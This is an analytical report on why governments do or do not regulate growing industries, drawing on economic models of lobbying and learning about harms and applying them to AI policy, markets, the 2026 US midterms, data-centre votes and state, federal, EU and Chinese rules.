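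Ownership of the platforms therefore seems to matter less than how hard it is to pass a law and defend it in court. Australia's governing party needed a few extra votes in one chamber, and the country's constitution protects free speech less strongly than America's. A US bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then survive the courts. Countries with no platforms of their own can also face American trade pressure when they tax or regulate them. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American firms.

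## Models of the race between regulators and a growing industry

Large industries have sometimes held off regulation for decades, yet in 1966 Congress voted to regulate America's carmakers without a single vote against. Economists' models might help explain the difference. These models don't measure how often commercial success weakens political will, but their authors have to state exactly where an industry's power comes from or what a government learns by waiting, both of which popular versions of the argument usually leave vague.

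### Policy for sale

The best-known model is about import tariffs. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which appeared in its final form in 1994, treat trade policy as something that a government sells. Each organised industry offers a schedule of donations, naming a sum for every set of tariffs the government might choose. The government wants the money for its next campaign but also cares about voters, so it picks the tariffs that maximise

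βW + (1 − β)C

Here W is the welfare of the whole population, C is total donations, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A government with β = 1 would ignore donations. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, a test of the model that borrowed its title, write the resulting tariff as

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α)] × (z/e)

The tariff rate is t. I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if not, and α is the share of the population that some lobby represents. The industry's output divided by competing imports is z, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises.

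The important term for this subject is z. When a tariff raises a product's price by $1, an industry that sells 1,000 units gains $1,000 and one that sells 100 gains $100, so the larger industry will pay more for the tariff. Domestic buyers lose what domestic producers gain, and the two sums cancel out in W. The net loss to the country comes from the trade that the tariff discourages. This loss is small if there are few imports before the tariff. A large industry with few foreign competitors will therefore pay a lot for a policy that reduces general welfare only slightly.

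Suppose lobbies represent half the population, the industry's output is four times imports, and e is 2. If the government cares equally about welfare and donations (β = 0.5), the tariff is 200%. If β is 0.98, the tariff is about 2%, and doubling the industry's output relative to imports raises it to about 4%.

Goldberg and Maggi used American barriers to manufactured imports in 1983, such as quotas, to estimate β, the weight the government put on welfare. They got about 0.98, which left a weight of only 0.02 on donations, though they could rule out zero. One reason is that the United States was fairly open to trade, with barriers covering about 13% of imports in the average industry. Their estimates also implied that lobbies represented more than 80% of Americans, which seems too high. Later estimates of that share were lower, but the weight on welfare was still large.

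When economists tested the best-known model of bought policy, they found that the government mostly served the public. They found only weak evidence that it favoured large industries: among organised industries, protection rose with output relative to imports, but the effect was not statistically significant. The economist Kala Krishna has since argued that the standard test of the model is easier to pass than people thought.

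Industries may still have considerable influence over safety rules, because β can vary. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000) describes later work in which parties give more weight to welfare when more voters understand the issue. Few voters in 1950 could have judged the danger of leaded petrol, and the industry's control of research helped to keep that number low.

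Safety rules also differ from tariffs because the harm they address can grow with the industry. If smokers buy twice as many cigarettes, both the industry's profits and the deaths double. A government that weighed profits against deaths would be no more lenient towards a large tobacco industry than a small one. For growth to weaken political will, it must have some other effect, such as making it worthwhile for companies to form a lobby. Grossman and Helpman's model doesn't cover that effect, because it takes the list of organised industries as given.

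Growth might even reduce lobbying. In *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) try to explain why so much government support goes to ailing industries. In their model, if a growing industry wins a favour, new firms enter and compete the gains away. In a declining industry nobody wants to build a new factory, so the existing firms keep what they win and lobby harder for it. American carmakers fit this well, since they won delays to the exhaust limits after their sales slumped.

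The argument is weaker for a growing industry that is hard to enter. Concentration seems to go with political activity. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2023) found that US mergers between 1999 and 2017 were associated with more lobbying, and to some extent with larger campaign contributions. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) shows in a model that market power and political power can reinforce each other, but only up to a point.

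### A race against a new interest group

In *Regulating AI* (2025), the political economist Steven Callander applies similar reasoning, without equations, to a technology whose harms nobody yet understands. If a government knew the best rule for a new technology from the start, it could pass the rule while the industry was small and had few allies, but nobody knows the best rule for AI. Laboratory tests reveal some harms, but Callander thinks people will discover most of the effects on society only by using the technology, so the government learns faster if the industry grows faster. Growth also gives the industry political power, which it can use to shape or block rules. By the time officials know which rule they want, they may be unable to pass it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, with the industry's political power as the reason the technology becomes harder to control.

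Politicians need votes, so in Callander's view an industry is powerful to the extent that it can deliver them, directly or indirectly. That depends on four things:

- Numbers, meaning how many voters work in the industry or for its suppliers and customers. British coal mining once had a great many, whereas social media companies have few.
- Message, or how much sympathy the public has for the industry. General Motors lost a good deal of it by setting detectives on Ralph Nader.
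- Money for campaigns and advertising.
- Coverage, meaning whether those voters live where the electoral system makes them count. Ten thousand jobs in one safe district are worth less than the same number spread over twenty marginal ones.

A commercially successful industry can buy political influence even when the economy depends little on it. Callander points out that the cryptocurrency industry was the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections, although few Americans depended on it for work or everyday payments.

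Callander expects the government's control to erode as AI grows but does not estimate how fast. There is reason to doubt that this always happens as an industry grows. Carmakers had plenty of money and workers in many states in 1966, but they still lost the fight over federal safety regulation.

The theory also covers competition within the industry. The first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own designs. This gives newcomers a reason to copy the established approach even if they have a better one. If the established approach later proves harmful, there may be no developed substitute, and substitutes have mattered in nearly every case where a large industry accepted strict rules.

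### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Callander's race would be easy to win if governments could learn about harms before the industry grew. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023; journal version 2024) assume they can. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Society learns about this risk as time passes, however many sectors have switched, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

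The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched to the technology cannot switch back. The new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

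A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems, because it would do more damage if it went wrong and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, so the direction of the result is more useful than the number of years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They suggest taxing its use at a different rate in each sector. Where that is impractical, a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and let the others use it.

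*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that full use brings benefits of 10 a year, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 40 a year. The first year of use is worth 10 − 12 = −2 on average, so a government that ignored learning would refuse. But after a year of full use, the government would know whether the technology is harmful. If it is safe, which has a 70% probability, it brings another 10 in the second year. If it is harmful, the government withdraws it. The second year is therefore worth 7 on average and the total is −2 + 7 = 5, so a full launch is worthwhile even though the government expects a net loss in the first year.

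If the government couldn't withdraw the technology, the same launch would be worth −2 in each year, and the government would do better not to start. With a slightly lower chance of harm, a limited launch could still be worthwhile for what it teaches. Gans explains how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption. Here, an optimistic regulator would approve the technology on present evidence, and a pessimistic one would not.

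| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn by using the technology** | Faster | Slower if optimistic; can be faster if pessimistic |
| **People learn as time passes** | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

Acemoglu and Lensman mostly describe the bottom right of this table, and Gans's case for speed is strongest at the top left. They therefore disagree about facts that could differ from one harm to another. Some harms, like that of CFCs, show up in the laboratory first, but the harm from cigarettes was much harder to see until millions of people had smoked for years. Gans observes that early testing works well for drugs and buildings but less well where a technology changes how people behave. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and do harm only once everyone is using it.

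Gans concludes that a pause is not necessarily the cautious choice. This holds only if the government can act on what it learns, and Gans leaves the industry's political power out of the model. Callander mainly adds to this by making reversibility depend on that power. An AI system that a government could easily withdraw in its first year may be politically impossible to withdraw in its tenth, even if withdrawing it is technically just as simple. Adoption then moves from the left column of the table to the right while the government is still learning.

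A newer model, from Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows for both ways of learning. A regulator faces a company that knows more about the technology and bears too little of the harm. In their solution, the regulator caps how far the company can scale up in each period and raises the cap as reassuring evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if the decision were entirely public. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows has probably seen a warning sign, so its slower pace also serves the public.

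Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never want to abandon later, so the regulator does not have to be bound to it in advance. The result covers a regulator who is tempted to give up a good rule, but not one who has lost the power to enforce it, because the regulator in the model can always impose the cap.

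### When does waiting pay? An illustration

An example with invented numbers can compare the risk of losing the power to regulate with the value of learning. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being seriously harmful. If it is harmful and no rule ever passes, the loss is 100. If a rule passes and turns out to be unnecessary, the loss is 20.

Acting now prevents the harm but loses 20 if the technology is safe, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14. Waiting until it is known whether the technology is harmful avoids needless regulation, but if it is harmful, the government then manages to pass a rule only with probability q. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.3 × 100 × (1 − q), or 30(1 − q), which is less than 14 only if q is above about 0.53.

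Now let q start at 1 and fall by 15% a year as the industry gains power.

| Years until the truth comes out | q | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 8.3 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 11.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 14.3 | 14 |

Waiting three years is still better than acting now, but waiting four is not. In this example, the government does better by waiting even when the delay cuts its chance of passing a rule by more than a third, because needless regulation is also expensive.

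The calculation so far doesn't include harm during the wait. Suppose a harmful technology does 5 units of damage each year before a rule arrives, and the rule can't undo it. A three-year wait then adds 15 units of damage in the cases where the technology is harmful and a rule eventually passes. The average loss from waiting rises from 11.6 to 14.3, and the longest wait worth accepting becomes two years.

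Visible harm can also make people angry enough to demand a rule. If an accident in the fourth year raised q from 0.52 to 0.8, the loss from a four-year wait would be 6, or 10.8 including the damage during the wait, and waiting would again be the better choice. A government can't count on this, since the Bayway deaths kept leaded petrol off the market only briefly. If the first clear sign of danger were itself a catastrophe, the anger would come too late to prevent the loss of 100.

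The example may overstate the cost of acting now, because a government can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. If it could do so early enough to avoid half the cost, acting now would cost only 7 on average, and even a two-year wait would be too long. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it might achieve this, but it would also give the industry a fixed date at which to attack a rule that turned out to be necessary.

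The 15% is the weakest number here, because nobody has measured how fast q falls as an industry grows. For cars, q seems to have been higher in 1966 than twenty years earlier. The nearest thing to a measurement of q is Meng and Rode's estimate that lobbying reduced the 2009 American climate bill's chances from 55% to 42%. Those figures happen to lie on either side of the break-even point in this example, but they describe only one bill.

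### Keeping a later rule possible

If the danger is that q falls, a government can try to slow its fall instead of choosing between a strict rule and none. Callander proposes two ways to do this. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong, which would shield regulation from politics. Opponents would then have to pass a new law to stop the agency, which usually takes 60 votes in the US Senate. Without such an agency, supporters of regulation would need those 60 votes. Callander would prefer a new agency, because companies are less likely to have captured it, but thinks that clearly assigning the job to an existing one would also help. Otherwise companies and campaigners will each seek out the friendliest agency. The Food and Drug Administration's defeat over cigarettes in 2000 shows what can happen when the assignment is unclear.

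Callander asks how the finance industry would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before, rather than after, the lending abuses of the 2000s. The bureau's independence can slow political pressure but doesn't remove it. In 2025 the Trump administration told its staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

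Even so, the kind of preparation Winter and Bullock recommend could be good value. In the illustration, suppose that spending 2 units on an agency and its legal powers slowed the fall in q from 15% a year to 5%. After four years q would be 0.81. Waiting would cost about 5.6, plus the 2 already spent, which is little more than half the cost of acting now.

Callander's other remedy is to let the industry grow but shape it so that market power doesn't turn into political power. For example, a government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most workers and the most popular products. It could also consider how regulating the makers of large models, or the makers of apps that use them, would divide the industry. Rival companies might then oppose each other in politics, as DuPont and its European competitors did over CFCs, and give officials information that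 a united industry would hide.

But competition may not make companies more candid. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li 2024) models a regulator who depends on developers for information about a new product. The more firms compete to develop it, the harder it is for the regulator to get the information needed to decide well. Splitting an industry could thus weaken its lobby but also leave officials less well informed. Callander's chapter mentions the earlier result but does not say which effect would be larger.

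Gans recommends funding research into several designs, including ones that the market neglects. By the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch. In nuclear power, for example, early choices reflected military needs more than safety or efficiency. Public research could keep a substitute available, which would reduce the losses from a strict rule and so make the rule easier to pass. It would also counter the pressure on newcomers to copy the first successful companies.

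*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a business that has built an AI supplier's system into its work and would find it expensive to switch. Because the business can't credibly threaten to leave, it gains little from checking for harm and checks less. The supplier therefore expects fewer penalties and spends less on safety, while still producing the paperwork that buyers require. In a numerical example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the supplier does nothing. With high switching costs and no outside audits, the supplier reduces this only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The exact figures come from assumed values, but their order suggests that independent audits, if strong enough, work even when customers can't easily leave.

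## AI, 2022 to 2026: the industry's economic weight and the rules governments made

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, more than a billion people use AI, and the United States is spending about $840 billion a year on data centres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) and the equipment inside them. Governments have had mixed results so far in Callander's race between a government's learning and an industry's political power. China, the European Union and several US states adopted binding rules while the industry grew, but Congress has passed no general law on AI, and the EU has postponed part of its own.

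### What the American economy would lose

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that this spending will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than building the railways, highways or telecoms networks took. For comparison, vehicles made up 4.0% of the economy in 1967, a year after Congress passed its car safety law.

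The comparison overstates AI's economic weight relative to cars, because the car figure counts what the country produced, while about 75% of the recent increase in data centre spending went on imports. If a company buys $100 million of computers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP does not change.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together with the rise in share prices that came with it, the spending had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

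Furman shaped the earlier debate with a more dramatic estimate, that the economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). The calculation subtracted this investment but not the imports that went with it, and it did not account for what else people would have done with the money. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that AI-related investment gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to growth.

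The stock market is the more important link. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release, and people spend more when their shares rise. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that share gains produced about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025, at a rate of 2.7 cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in the value of shares would cut spending by about $81 billion, or a quarter of 1% of GDP. Furman expects that if the building boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would not resemble a recession. That estimate comes from one model, and a disorderly crash could do more damage.

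Americans depend much less on AI in their daily work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, though use was growing fast, and that its effects on jobs and productivity were still small. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure, adjusted for how intensively existing workers and machines are used, that grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

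A rule that applied only to the most advanced models would affect users even less, because they could keep using the existing ones. Investors would lose more, since share prices reflect the profits they expect from future models. Economic dependence on AI is therefore mostly dependence on expectations, as it was for leaded petrol in 1926, but with AI, millions of pension accounts are exposed if the expectations fall. Dependence at work could quickly become as great. Programmers already rely heavily on AI, and a company that has reorganised itself around AI agents will find them harder to give up than one that uses a chatbot to draft emails.

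### Recession as an argument against rules

Officials have used the boom as a reason not to regulate AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk recession. He did not name a rule, but the administration was drafting an order against state AI laws that month. Furman's later estimates suggest that Sacks exaggerated the danger. A forecast can influence policy even if it is mistaken, as the oil refiners' forecast of closures did inside the US government in 1973.

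Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. Two days after the elections, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%. Investors lost about $1 trillion in its biggest technology companies alone. Nam (2026), in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, attributes the fall to fear that Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centres. The index recovered only 0.3% the next day, according to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*.

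President Trump blamed the Democrats for the crash and told Americans that their retirement savings had fallen because of the election. He also said "only foolish leadership" would refuse the riches that AI brings.

This kind of pressure hardly existed in the earlier cases. Tobacco companies had to hire lobbyists to tell Congress what a rule would cost, whereas investors in AI priced in the mere possibility of rules within two days, and anyone with a pension could see the effect. The investors may have been wrong, and one investment analyst told Mollman that the market had overreacted, since the elections would not stop the building of data centres. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the market's fall has made its members more cautious.

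### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC in AI politics, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future's main donors include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules on AI (preemption). The industry argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

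However, AI companies do not all want the same thing. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to the network. Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit to spend the company's donations on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive and researchers gave to the super PACs themselves.

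Gage, using a tracker run by the publication Transformer, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups that wanted light rules spent $27.9 million of it, and groups that wanted stricter ones spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker, Tech Influence Watch, which puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. The two trackers probably include different groups. By Gage's count, supporters of regulation outspent their opponents, as the companies that expected to gain from the Waxman-Markey climate bill did in 2009 and 2010.

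The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined figure a little lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped defeat an opponent without electing an ally. The spending could still have deterred legislators elsewhere who were thinking of writing an AI bill, an effect that election results would not show.

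After the primaries, the two networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the direct spending that Sledge tracked had gone to contested general-election races. Among these races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, with $4.8 million for the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. The network was also on the losing side of competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

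Public First did better only among Democrats. Most of its Republican candidates lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than either network's money. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates for being too close to the AI industry. They targeted only ten candidates, all of whom lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the swing are hard to separate.

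Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favouring rapid adoption of AI. This figure would be informative only if Republicans who kept their seats had noticeably different records.

The networks' spending is also weak evidence of what voters thought of AI rules. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. In Callander's terms, the industry has plenty of money but a poor message, so Leading the Future presumably judged that defending it openly would lose votes.

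### The votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures that favoured them. The opponents' one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments. Nine of the 40 wins were advisory. Opponents had also won all six of the year's earlier votes, bringing their total to 46 of 47, according to McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

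Places that hold such votes are not typical, because someone there usually had to collect signatures against a project. But opposition is common across the country. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters did too.

James Q. Wilson's scheme helps to explain why data centres are politically weaker than most large industries. A data centre's users live all over the world, but its neighbours worry about their own electricity bills and water, so they have a stronger reason to organise. Few neighbours work there. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Residents also give up little by voting no, because the chatbot on their phones works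 just as well if the computers are in another state.

National politicians have noticed local opposition to data centres. In August Trump wrote that areas rejecting them risked becoming "backwards and poor", but by October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend" to win their support.

Texas has more data centres than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the country's planned capacity, according to Bickerton (2026) in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Its voters nevertheless elected as governor Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections for water, electricity supplies and household bills. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, counts her among three new Democratic governors who promised to re-examine the expansion. These promises have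 not yet been carried out, and Republicans keep control of the Texas Senate.

Loudoun County in Virginia restricted new data centres even though it depends on them for tax revenue. It has the world's largest cluster, which provides more than a third of its general revenue. In March 2025 the county stopped approving new data centres automatically and began to require a public hearing and a vote on each. The rule does not apply to existing buildings, so the county kept its income while limiting further growth. Most of the towns that voted in 2026, like the American states that banned cigarettes in the 1890s, had no such income to protect.

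Councils sometimes value the promised income more than residents do. In July 2026 the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion of bonds for two data centre projects, along with an agreement for payments in place of taxes. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a December vote on both decisions.

### Did voters want rules on advanced AI?

The industry's growth clearly produced a backlash, but banning a data centre does not regulate AI models. Americans may want stricter rules on AI itself, or they may only want fewer data centres nearby and lower bills.

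Polls gave very different figures for how much AI mattered in the election, most likely because they asked different questions. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Buchanan's firm found only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. A voter who cares most about prices but also strongly about AI will choose prices if allowed one answer, and will rate both as important if asked about each. Data centres also raise electricity bills, so some voters may have seen them as part of the cost of living.

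When pollsters ask directly about regulation, support is high:

- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. Majorities of both parties want more.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival.
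- MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.
- In Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten said the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

These answers go well beyond objections to local noise. But people give up nothing by supporting regulation in a survey, and none of these questions asked them to accept a slower or more expensive service in return.

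Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that even AI's heaviest users and biggest fans favour more regulation. If users protected AI as they partly protected TikTok, the heaviest users should want the least. In its earlier survey, *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), many people regularly used AI for questions about health or budgeting but disliked the companies and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers. Culpepper and Thelen would say that such users depend on the product without loving it, which gives a company little power over politicians. The TikTok case is still a reason for caution about concluding that users won't protect AI, because politicians began to worry about TikTok's users only when the app was about to disappear.

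People who earn their living from AI are divided over how strictly to regulate it. Investors in OpenAI finance the campaign for light rules, but employees of AI companies help finance Guardrails Alliance and Public First.

By replacing Republicans with Democrats, the election probably changed Congress's views on data centres more than its views on advanced models. Newsweek scored every member's record on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres the average Republican scored 3.64 and the average Democrat 1.97, but on safety and regulation the two parties' averages were close. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, also sees no single mandate on AI in the Democrats' victory. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had called on lawmakers in September to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers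 to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026), but that is not yet evidence of political will.

So the industry's growth has strengthened the will to regulate its most visible part. Growth has also produced broad public support for rules on advanced models, but few voters rank the issue first, and an organised industry can often outlast that kind of support.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the discussion Mills reported that wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centres, and that AI executives' own warnings and public distrust of social media companies had fed that anxiety. If he is right, a local vote was one of the few ways people could express it. Whatever the voters intended, slowing construction would also slow AI somewhat by making computing power scarcer.

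### State laws on advanced models

American states wrote the country's first binding safety rules for the most advanced models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though his main stated objection was that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

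New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also softened her state's RAISE Act, which Bores had co-written. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on a maximum of $1 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

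| State | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 |

The weak claim predicts roughly this pattern. California has the most AI jobs and tax revenue to lose, and its governor rejected a strict bill before accepting a milder one. Illinois has the least at stake of the three states, and its law requires the most. Rivalry with China can't explain the difference, because it affects all three states equally. But three laws are a very small sample, and Illinois legislators acted last, when models were more capable and there were two earlier laws to build on.

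The states acted quickly by historical standards. California's law took effect a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, while American smokers waited 15 years for a warning label after the 1950 studies linking smoking to cancer. But publishing a safety framework costs very little for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and nobody has yet shown that the state laws reduce harm.

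### Washington's mixture of leniency and force

The industry's allies have tried several times to override the states. In 2025 the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in Trump's tax bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws that the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't itself cancel a state law, and Illinois passed its act seven months later.

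Supporters of preemption gave both economic growth and competition with China as reasons, so the two are hard to separate. Neither was enough to persuade the Senate. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected to losing their powers. The growth of social media had also made politicians less willing to trust AI, and senators who had spent years failing to regulate social media did not want to block the states from protecting children online.

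Federal policy on the models themselves is less consistent. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

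The withdrawal counts against the strong claim, because an administration that had made AI growth a national priority took a leading American company's best products off the market during the investment boom. But several things made this easier than regulating the whole industry. Customers could switch to older models or to another company's. Officials used powers they already had, so Congress did not have to vote. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had tried to restrict military use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the restriction on its products lasted only 19 days.

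Export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals. Competition with China is usually an argument against regulating AI companies, but it can also give a government a reason, and the legal power, to stop them. Officials who regard an industry as strategically important may set lenient rules on safety but strict rules on who can have its products.

In September the administration returned to voluntary measures. Franzen describes a White House accord that relies on the companies' own safeguards, external audits and board oversight, and creates no regulator. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had started the discussions and circulated language that became part of the text. His role looks more like the influence of a concentrated interest than an effect of rivalry with China, because that rivalry does not require the government to let a regulated company help write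 its own pledge.

### Europe and China

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before it had much of an AI industry. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. But the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses, including systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and some to August 2028.

Rivalry and expected profits explain the delay better than Europe's existing dependence on AI, since Europe has only a few significant developers and far less data centre investment than the United States. The European Commission's official reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the Trump administration had criticised European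 technology rules. The underlying fear was that Europe was falling behind economically. The EU loosened its rules on gene-edited crops for much the same reason, hoping to gain an industry it didn't have. The delay left the duties on the most powerful AI models in place, so it is weak evidence about whether Europe would restrain them.

China regulated chatbots before any other large economy. Its August 2023 rules require companies that offer chatbots to the public to register them and keep out politically forbidden content. An earlier draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final version required only effective measures to improve it, and exempted systems that the public could not use. Officials softened the rules during an economic slowdown, while Chinese developers were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and either could explain the change. The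 strictest parts, on political content, survived because the Communist Party values control of information more than the revenue it might lose.

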